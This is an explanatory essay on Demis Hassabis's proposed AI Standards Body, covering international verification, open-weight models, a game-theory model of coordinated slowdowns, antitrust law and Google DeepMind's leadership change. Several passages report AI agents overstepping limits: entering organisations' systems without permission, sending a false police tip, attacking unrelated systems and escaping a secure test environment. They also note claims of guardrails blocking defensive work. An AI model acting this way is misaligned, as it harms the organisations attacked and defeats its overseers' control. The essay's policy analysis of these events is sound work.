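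*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers precedents other than the IAEA. One is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which monitors precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons. Chips resemble precursors more than they resemble plutonium, because both have many legitimate uses. The paper also discusses treating cloud companies like banks, since customers have to go through both, and aligning national rules without a formal treaty. But it warns that an IAEA for AI, like the original, would depend on the consent of states and could not enforce rules by itself.

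Consent would be especially hard to get from the United States and China, which lead the world in AI. The NPT exempts both from full inspections. An AI inspectorate would need a level of access that the IAEA has never had, because it would have to inspect the most valuable programmes of the most powerful states.

If they did consent, the nuclear model would be reasonable for monitoring training hardware, but it is of little use to a body that tests finished models, which is what Hassabis proposes.

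### What inspectors could verify

IAEA inspectors check whether governments are keeping a promise they made in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). No government has made a similar promise about AI, so AI inspectors would have nothing definite to check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore treats the inspectorate and the treaty as separate institutions, alongside regulation within each country.

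The paper suggests beginning with simple questions about whether a company that released a frontier model notified the national authorities, shared its risk assessment and gave outside evaluators access. According to the paper, this would be manageable because a new generation of frontier models appeared only every one to two years. That estimate is out of date, as OpenAI alone released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between July and November 2026. The questions are still good, but inspectors would have to ask them far more often.

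If governments agreed to limit the training of large models, they would need closer checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one scheme in which inspectors would visit data centres to confirm the number and type of chips. They could then ignore sites too small for a large training run. The larger sites also run services that people depend on, so inspectors couldn't close them and would need a way to tell permitted work from forbidden training.

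Small sites are a problem too, because developers are learning to spread one training run over several places. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 operations and exempts sites with fewer than 5,000 chips. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a site with 10,000 chips would reach the limit in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, and inspectors would be watching it. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could do the same work in the same time if their owner linked them without losing speed, and all ten would be exempt. The owner would actually lose some speed, but might accept that to avoid inspection.

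*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, so a country would have to defeat several at once to cheat. They include security features inside AI chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and programmes that protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that declarations were correct and complete, as the IAEA's do. Engineers still have to build and test much of this equipment, so it couldn't support a treaty immediately.

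A treaty would also need rules for what happens when a check fails. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that anyone proposing an IAEA for AI should specify what the system would attest, what would trigger closer scrutiny and how the response would escalate. It cites the IAEA's routine and special inspections as an example but acknowledges that enforcement becomes difficult when governments are in conflict.

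Hassabis answers none of these questions for foreign governments. His Standards Body could still help with the second. If several countries trusted its benchmarks, they could agree that a high score on, say, a test of biological knowledge would lead to a closer inspection, wherever the developer was based.

### Foreign companies that want American customers

Without a treaty, the plan depends on access to the American market. Its compulsory tests could cover foreign and open-weight models, so a French or Chinese company could face the same conditions in the United States as Google.

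The Standards Body would be American, but it could have influence well beyond the country's borders. Kahn compares it with the FDA, whose decisions on medicines many other regulators follow in practice. If its tests were strict and widely trusted, smaller countries might accept a pass from it instead of testing every model themselves.

But ITPro points out that Hassabis offers foreign companies no other reason to submit to American approval, and a Chinese lab would have good reasons to refuse, since it would be giving an unreleased model to a body that worked with American security agencies. Kahn reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent said in July that the United States would investigate whether Chinese AI companies were stealing American technology. OpenAI would be very unlikely to give its next model to a Chinese body on the same terms. The IAEA's Statute forbids its staff to take instructions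 from any government, and an American body overseen by Washington couldn't credibly promise that.

Restricting access to the market has no effect on a government that builds a model for its own use. Kahn notes that a military model would never need approval for sale in the United States but could still endanger people everywhere. Finding such models would take inspections or intelligence work.

### What the body could do about Kimi K3

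The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kahn wrote that it almost matched the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Because it is an open-weight model, it is a useful test of how far the plan could reach.

If the tests were already compulsory and Moonshot skipped them before publishing K3's weights, the company could not legally sell its own K3 service to Americans. If the law were broad enough, American cloud companies would also have to stop offering the model, and most businesses would then stop using it. But people could still download a copy from a foreign website and run it on their own machines. A criminal gang abroad could use it to attack American hospitals without deploying anything in the American market.

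The ban would therefore work best against people who obey the law, some of whom would lose a useful defensive tool. In July the AI company Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese model to fight an autonomous cyberattack because the guardrails on American models got in the way, according to a Fortune headline in Kahn's column.

Persuading Moonshot to submit K3 before publication would help only if the company was willing to act on the results. If the model failed, Moonshot could give up the American market and publish it anyway. If it passed because it refused dangerous requests, others could train the refusals out of their own copies, so testers would have to judge an open-weight model by what it could do without safeguards.

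That would make the tests harder for open-weight models than for closed ones. OpenAI can filter users' requests and block people who misuse its model, so a closed model might pass despite a dangerous ability that should probably count against an open-weight model. A strict pass mark could keep American companies from releasing open-weight frontier models while people in other countries went on using Chinese ones. Hassabis wants open-source representatives on the board, but he doesn't say how the tests should handle this difference.

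The Standards Body could still download K3 after publication and test it within days, without Moonshot's permission. If the model could find a certain kind of software flaw, the body could warn companies to check their products for it before attackers did. For models that are already public, a warning service would be more valuable than a ban.

Only the Chinese government could reliably stop a Chinese company from publishing dangerous weights. Before the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, some observers thought China might restrict exports of its best models. President Xi Jinping's speech there in favour of openness made that look less likely, according to Kahn.

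### Chinese and European responses

After a meeting in June, China called for a global AI organisation open to every country rather than one led by the United States, ITPro reports. Xi said in Shanghai that countries should develop AI together and that no single country should dominate it. He offered Chinese technology and training to developing countries, and China is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

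Xi was setting out Chinese policy rather than answering Hassabis's essay point by point, but his offer competes directly with Altman's. A developing country that can get good Chinese models for free has less reason to accept American rules in return for access. China also benefits from an "open" organisation that it founded, though governments that dislike American control may not prefer Chinese control. All 193 UN member states had a seat at a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A forum of that size has a better claim to represent the world, but it would struggle to update technical tests every quarter.

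ITPro objects that rivals need not heed an American body, which is legally correct but matters less if they adopt similar tests for their own reasons. Chinese companies and hospitals are also vulnerable to hacking and disease, so Beijing could use the same test for dangerous biology without recognising the Standards Body's authority.

European governments are less hostile to American leadership but don't want to depend on it. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, thinks Europe will have to follow the United States on regulation, according to Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026). That is plausible for testing, because most leading labs are American. But the EU already has binding rules for powerful models, and passing an American body's tests would not exempt a company from them. Britain has its own testers at the AI Security Institute.

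*Señales de alerta* (Zeballos Báez, 2026) reports that the European Commission also requested safety reports directly from the large AI companies in October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that hacking and "rogue AI" incidents were undermining trust (The Irish Times, *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit*, 2026). Europe and the United States could save work by sharing test results while each kept its own power to block a model. Hassabis's essay leaves room for this but doesn't propose it.

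### What Hassabis said in Dublin

Hassabis spoke at the same Dublin summit on 14 October, two months after stepping down as chief executive. According to Aristegui Noticias, he called for some kind of international body to set standards for developing and using AI safely. He wanted a certification process that matched the risks and adapted quickly to changes in the technology, so that regulation would not hold back innovation. Aristegui Noticias reports no comparison with the IAEA, although The Irish Times' headline referred to the nuclear industry.

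Hassabis was responding to a series of incidents involving AI agents. Some had tried to get into real organisations' computer systems without permission, and one had sent a false tip to the police during an automated test. He called them "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He said the damage had been limited because the systems were not yet very powerful, but that worse could happen within a year or two unless companies and governments improved security.

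In July, Hassabis wanted an American body first and hoped that shared international standards would follow. Later, in Dublin, he asked for an international body directly. But certifying models would not require inspectors to enter anyone's data centres. He is also not reported to have said which governments would join, or what the body could do if one of them refused to cooperate.

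## Could the body slow AI development?

Hassabis mentions a slowdown in one clause of his essay, saying that if the danger became serious enough, the Standards Body could go as far as "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". While the body remained voluntary, it could do little to stop a lab that wanted to keep going, and the labs could break American antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together. An act of Congress could fix both problems, but only within the United States.

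### What the clause leaves open

Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary. If the board decided, its industry members would be voting on their competitors' schedules. He also doesn't say what would trigger a slowdown, how long it could last or how anyone would check that the labs had complied.

Slowing AI development could mean delaying releases, limiting training or limiting how labs use their models internally. Anyone could see whether labs had delayed their releases, but the labs could keep training stronger models and using them internally. Limiting training would slow progress more, but inspectors would have to monitor the labs' data centres. Limits on internal use would most directly address Hassabis's worry about AI that improves itself, but inspectors would need to know what a lab's researchers and AI agents were doing every day. The Standards Body would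 see a model only in the last 30 days before release, so it could check for delayed releases and little else.

*Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the plan by describing a referee "with the power to hit pause". Hassabis's essay mentions no power to order a lab to stop.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) summarises a more complete design, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models once they are notified. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The Standards Body's tests could determine both when a pause starts and when it ends. This design would be less useful if the worry was the pace of the whole field, since no single model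 would have failed.

### Why each lab keeps going

The numbers in this example are invented. Labs A and B each choose whether to pause for a year. Each number reflects both a lab's profits and its share of the danger from racing, and a higher number is better for the lab.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **Lab A continues** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

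If B pauses, A gets 8 by continuing and 6 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 3 by continuing and 1 by pausing. A therefore gains 2 by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both continue and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both paused.

With a penalty of 3 for continuing, A would get 5 instead of 8 if B paused and 0 instead of 3 if B continued, so A would do better by pausing in either case. But this assumes the body always catches a lab that continues. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 1.5, less than the 2 a lab gains by continuing. For pausing to remain the better choice, the chance of detection would have to exceed two thirds, or the penalty would have to be larger.

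Good monitoring could deter cheating even without a penalty, because a lab that caught its rival cheating could resume development. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over the year. If B cheats from the start and A finds out after one month, B gets one month at the rate of 8 and eleven at the rate of 3, or about 3.4, well below the 6 it would have had by pausing. If A takes eight months to find out, B gets about 6.3, which is more than it would have had by pausing. A fixed end date would also be risky, since a lab that cheated in the last few weeks would face no response.

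A third lab, Lab C, might stay outside the agreement and keep building. If it took so many customers and created so much danger that a joint pause was worth only 2 each to A and B, they would have no reason to sign, because they would get 3 each by continuing. This would be true even if the body could detect every breach. If C were far behind, the pause might still be worth 5 each, and A and B could maintain it until C began to catch up.

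The example assumes that racing ahead alone is attractive. If A and B thought AI so dangerous that a lone leader would get only 5, each would rather pause if it trusted the other to pause too. They would then need reliable monitoring more than fines.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking every lab to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

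### The terms on which labs say they would slow down

In an essay Felstead quoted in June, Anthropic's research institute wrote that it expected the company to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. The institute asked for labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and for agreement on what would start and end the pause and who would settle disputes. It argued that if Anthropic paused alone, another company would take the lead. These conditions suggest that Anthropic sees the problem largely as a lack of trust.

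In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

Amodei went further on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had.

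Amodei's plan has three steps. The first is to admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do whatever its rivals did. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which he said would need government support. The third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk because current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

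Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all responded favourably to Amodei the same day, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman welcomed consistent federal safety requirements and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. He didn't name a limit on training or say how long OpenAI would accept one. Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if every other big company joined, but by the time he backed Amodei he no longer ran Google DeepMind.

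OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the charter never defines what counts as such a project, so OpenAI could always say that no rival qualified.

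Labs sometimes pause training voluntarily. In late September OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment, according to a headline Fortune ran beside the Associated Press story. Pausing to fix a known fault is much easier to justify to investors than waiting while a competitor catches up.

By November, Amodei wanted laws to limit the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, along with rules to pace frontier development more generally. He still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

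### When a joint slowdown breaks the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds of agreement, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", so the companies can't defend them by pointing to good results. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as illegal per se, because rivals would be promising not to develop or sell products.

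The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. A lab that decides alone to pause is fairly safe because it has made no agreement, while a formal pact among labs carries the most risk. Felstead also considers a version in which each lab signs a separate contract with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers pauses, which is roughly the role the Standards Body would play. This version is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. Firm commitments, monitoring and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but they are also good evidence that the labs made an agreement.

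A safety argument may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about AI, where a disaster would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. But a lab's lawyers would also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

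A 2004 law gives standards organisations some antitrust protection. Courts judge their standard-setting by the rule of reason, and an organisation that notifies the government of its work owes only single damages if it loses. To qualify, it needs open procedures, a balance of interests and an appeals process, which Hassabis's plan lacks. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part, and the older joint-research law it amended excludes agreements to restrict output, as Felstead notes. The Standards Body would therefore have a stronger legal position if it wrote a demanding test and let each lab release its model once the model passed than if it told all the labs to wait six months.

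Federal supervision authorised by Congress could protect a slowdown from antitrust law. In *Silver* (1963), the New York Stock Exchange had made its members cut their direct wires to two Texas dealers, and the Supreme Court let the dealers sue because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In *Gordon* (1975), the Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had let the SEC review them and the SEC had done so. Private encouragement from officials would not be enough. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Court rejected that defence from oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol.

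Congress could also require the slowdown itself. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so Felstead considers this the cleanest solution. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth would work this way.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could help sooner by explaining what they would allow. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones on 23 February 2026, according to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. Uncertainty may already discourage useful work. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic used only models that were already public when they tested each other's models in 2025. But the lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate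 over an exemption suggests. New guidelines would reassure labs, but could not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

### The lawsuit over Amodei's proposal

Within a week, on 18 September, four subscribers to AI services filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. They want triple damages and a court order making the companies stop, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

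The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. Amodei wrote that certain safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. A day after that, Chris Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat these statements as an offer, an acceptance and proof that the companies knew the legal risk.

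*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They will have to prove that these companies did more than slow down independently. Rivals may legally watch and copy one another as long as they haven't agreed to do so. The public statements contain no schedule or shared limit, but the weeks of private work that Lehane described could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed.

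### Should the body have this power?

Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, which is a good reason to consider the slowdown clause the most important part of Hassabis's plan. A test shortly before release can reveal a danger but gives researchers little of the extra time he thinks they need. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also supports restraint in principle, and presents rules within one country as more promising than international ones, though neither as very promising.

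Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion, but the administration later called the labs' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises his terms to technology leaders at a White House meeting on 29 September as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A federally supervised slowdown is therefore unlikely while he is president, unless he changes his mind.

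In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, and agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

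Ferguson's and Karpf's objections are strong reasons not to let the labs decide when to slow down. A government agency could make that decision on the Standards Body's advice, but a legally required slowdown might still protect whichever lab was leading when it began. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would help smaller rivals catch up during a slowdown. Any rival that caught up would then be in the same position as Lab C in the example, so the rules would have to cover it as soon as it reached the frontier.

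## What did Hassabis's move from chief executive to chair change?

On 5 August 2026, three weeks after publishing his essay, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. The move gave him more time to campaign for the Standards Body, but he no longer runs the lab whose models the body would test.

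### The new arrangement

In messages to staff that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, wrote that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, was taking over as senior vice president. Nobody inherited Hassabis's title of chief executive. Kavukcuoglu oversees the development of Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app, and reports to Pichai.

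Hassabis still advises Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders on models and research, and works with Pichai on what his message calls "strategic and global AGI matters". According to Reuters journalist Kenrick Cai, a Google spokesperson said Hassabis would study the effects of AGI on society and have few direct reports.

Google announced the same day that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, who had worked there for 27 years, was leaving to found Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up research in machine learning, science and engineering. Oriol Vinyals of the Gemini project went with him. Google is investing in the new company and will supply its cloud computing. A Google spokesperson said Dean's departure was unconnected to Hassabis's move, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). The share price still fell about 4%.

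### Why he gave up the job

Hassabis told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that the two had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on shaping the future of AGI, and that Hassabis was already spending much of his time on work outside the company.

In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) reports a similar account from two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking. They said nobody had pushed him out, and that he had struggled to find satisfaction as a technology executive instead of a scientist. He had been handing more and more of the Gemini work to Kavukcuoglu.

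Google's earlier appointments support this account. In June 2025 Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, a new post reporting directly to him, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Kavukcuoglu moved from London to California but stayed on as DeepMind's chief technology officer under Hassabis. Martin Peers argued in The Information that the announcement didn't mean much because, by August 2026, Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day and Hassabis was its public face.

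Others linked the change to Google's difficulties. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google had promised to release its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June but still hadn't released it in August, after missing three dates. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's best available model behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on giving coding too little priority.

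Google was also losing people. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic. More than 580 employees signed a letter objecting to an April contract that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned over the contract. Some staff complained that they rarely saw Hassabis, though a Google spokesperson said he was often in the London office and regularly visited California.

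Axios reported that Google did not publicly attribute the change to the delays, and according to Cai, the company gave no details about what prompted it. Neither amounts to a denial that the delays were a cause. Pichai did not mention missed dates in his message, but he wrote that Google has areas "where we need to improve" and must accelerate its work.

Engineers who spoke to Nolan also thought Google was tightening its control of DeepMind from its headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and its freedom to choose research, and that London remained important. But the new structure gives Pichai a more direct line to the person running Gemini.

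The delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro cannot have started the change, because Kavukcuoglu's promotion came a year before Google missed the first release date. It also came before Gemini 3 briefly outperformed every rival in late 2025. But the delays may explain why Google completed the handover when it did. If Hassabis was tired of product work and Google wanted its products sooner, they could easily have agreed on the handover.

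The accounts therefore conflict less than they first appear to. The evidence is weakest on who first suggested the move. Albergotti's sources knew Hassabis's thinking but may have wanted to protect his reputation. The engineers described how the change looked to people lower in the organization, and they do not seem to have taken part in the decision.

### Did he leave to build the Standards Body?

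There is no good evidence that Hassabis became chair to work on the Standards Body. Neither he nor Pichai mentions it, regulation or the July essay in his message. Both men write about the "future of AGI", which could include a new regulator but could equally mean advising governments on jobs or directing research inside Alphabet.

The press connected Hassabis's change of role to his watchdog proposal after The Wall Street Journal reported that he had spent part of his last weeks as chief executive discussing a safety body with officials and rival labs. According to ifeng's summary, a Google spokesperson told the Journal that Hassabis had chosen the new role and would focus more on scientific breakthroughs and the direction of AGI. The spokesperson also supported his work on safety, but did not say that it was why he changed jobs.

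Some later coverage went further, such as Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026), which said Hassabis was "using his move" to press for independent oversight. He plausibly used the extra time this way, but readers could easily take the phrase to mean that he moved for this purpose.

If Albergotti's sources are right, Hassabis began withdrawing from the job about a year before he published the essay, and by then he may already have expected to give it up. Even so, wanting to work on the proposal may well have been one of his reasons for leaving.

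Hassabis also has commitments besides the Standards Body. He told staff that he would be "leaning into" his job at Isomorphic Labs, and repeated his belief that the most important use of AI is to improve human health. Albergotti found him most animated when he talked about that company. So Hassabis has more time than he did in July, but he is not campaigning for regulation full-time.

### The conflict of interest

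Hassabis was chief executive when he asked the government to set up a body that would examine his own products. He is now chair and no longer decides when Google releases a model, so there is less reason to suspect him of shaping the rules to suit a particular launch. But he still holds two senior posts at a company the body would regulate, and that company would help fund the body.

Google could also gain from the plan. It already has the lawyers and security teams it would need to comply, as Axios pointed out in July, while a smaller competitor might have to hire them.

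Google could also benefit from a coordinated slowdown. In August its models were about six months behind the best in coding, according to Albergotti, and a slowdown could let it catch up with its rivals' existing models while they waited to release new ones. A cynic could read the slowdown clause in Hassabis's essay as a request for more time for Google.

His record is good evidence against that reading. He said in January, shortly after Gemini 3 had led the field, that he would support a pause if every other big company joined, and he had been asking for international oversight since 2023. His views have been much steadier than Google's place in the rankings, which suggests he holds them sincerely. But an official deciding whether to trust the plan would still have to consider how Google might use it, since Hassabis's sincerity does not protect against misuse.

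Hassabis also has a less obvious interest through Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. The Standards Body might decide to test specialised biology models, so he could be advising on rules that apply to two of the companies where he holds senior posts.

Dean told The New York Times that his new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests, according to Axios' earlier report, and suggested that this was easier outside a public company like Alphabet. Several people told Reuters (2025) that Hassabis had similarly sought independence for DeepMind because he believed only a laboratory detached from Google's profit motive could develop AI responsibly. By that earlier reasoning, someone designing a regulator for Google should probably not work there.

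Leaving Alphabet would not satisfy all of Hassabis's critics. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), objected to the July essay's proposal because it would "give industry regulatory power", according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. He objects to who controls the body, so his complaint would apply even if its founder had no connection to any lab. But for critics who mainly distrust Hassabis's motives, resigning from Alphabet would help much more than changing jobs within it.

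### What he can still promise on Google's behalf

The plan's voluntary stage works only if the labs hand over their models for testing. Before August, Hassabis ran the lab that built Gemini and could offer it himself, though he would probably have needed Pichai's support for anything that delayed an important product. Now Kavukcuoglu and Pichai decide, and Hassabis can only advise them.

The new leaders are under pressure to move quickly. Axios reported that Kavukcuoglu told staff they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". A Reuters report carried by Euronext said leaders of Google's cloud business welcomed the appointment and expected it to make Gemini more product-oriented. One Google executive told Albergotti that people there felt the change would help speed up AI development. Hassabis had said in Davos that a slightly slower pace might be good for society, but his move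 to chair may have led his own lab to speed up.

This could affect the Standards Body when a model is already late. Suppose Google finishes a new version of Gemini two months behind schedule, and the body asks for the full 30 days to test it. If Google starts the review only once the model is ready to sell, it will launch three months late. Google could avoid much of the extra delay by letting the body test the model while its own engineers finish their checks. Hassabis can recommend this but can't schedule it himself, so Google's managers would have to plan for it and accept that a bad result could still hold up the release.

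Hassabis may have lost less power than the change of title suggests. Kavukcuoglu was already making many of the daily decisions, and Pichai still listens to Hassabis. Google also still supported common standards after he stepped down. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that in early September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were arguing for safety standards that the industry would develop alongside government oversight. Google was also one of the three companies planning SAFA.

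However, supporting standards in general is easier than delaying a product, and the difference matters in negotiations with other labs. In September Amodei could commit Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman could speak for OpenAI. Only Pichai or Kavukcuoglu could have made a similar promise for Google.

### His role since August

Hassabis has continued to argue publicly for oversight, as he did in Dublin in October, but not as part of any official duties. He doesn't appear to have taken or turned down a formal post in any new standards body.

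Hassabis would be a strong candidate to help set up an international AGI watchdog, since he knows the technology and the heads of the other labs. But he could not credibly fill one of the independent seats on the board he described to Axios, because he is Alphabet's chief scientist and a rule like FINRA's against business ties would exclude him.

Hassabis could sit on the watchdog's board as one of its industry members, but he would need to stay out of decisions about Google's models and any vote on slowing down Google's competitors. If the watchdog tested specialised biology models, he would also need to stay out of decisions about Isomorphic's. To lead the watchdog as an independent chair, he would have to leave Alphabet first.

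## What has come of the proposal since July 2026?

In early December 2026 the United States still had no Standards Body like the one Hassabis proposed. The Trump administration worked on a similar plan over the summer, but the plan stalled in August. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then continued working on SAFA, which would do some of the same work without government supervision.

### The White House plan

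On 17 July, three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent AI regulator similar to FINRA. The regulator would report to the SEC. According to the article as carried by Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet seen it.

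The plan was probably too far along to be a response to the essay, but it may well have grown partly out of Hassabis's conversations with Bessent early in the summer. Hassabis was due in Washington the following week to lobby for his own version.

Bloomberg's sources said the plan was meant to satisfy both AI companies, which wanted predictable rules after the government's interventions in June, and Wall Street firms, which wanted to reduce the risk of AI-assisted hacking. Both industries would help set the safety standards. That may explain the choice of the SEC, which already supervises Wall Street, but it was unclear what the SEC would do about AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public, though both were considering it. It was also unclear who would fund the regulator and what it would test. Hassabis had been vague about the tests too.

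Officials sped up their work after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and AI stocks fell. But David Sacks, who was still advising Trump, concluded from the Chinese model that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI models.

Chris Fall resigned in July after three months as director of CAISI, the government's existing testing centre, leaving it without a permanent head, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

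### Why the plan stalled

The administration drafted an executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that build the most advanced models, and officials circulated it internally, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By 28 August progress had reportedly stopped, as Hess wrote in *US still pinning down AI approach* (2026). The order would have given the labs an official body to deal with, but only an act of Congress could make the tests compulsory for every developer.

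Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had raised concerns about a national AI regulator in a call with Trump shortly before, during the week of 17 August, according to a Politico report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*. 李 reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also publicly opposed the plan.

By early September officials had two options left. One was a FINRA-style body funded by the companies it oversaw. The other was a voluntary scheme like the film ratings of the Motion Picture Association, Hollywood's trade group. No law requires films to be rated, but many cinemas won't show unrated ones. A similar label on an AI model might put off cautious customers, but the developer could still sell the model to everyone else.

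Constantin sees a pattern in which officials propose a binding review, hear from the industry, and then propose a voluntary one instead. The timing of Zuckerberg's call fits that account, but it doesn't prove that he stopped the order. Trump had already balked at a milder order in May, and Sacks opposed government approval of models. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. The plan probably already had weak support when Zuckerberg called.

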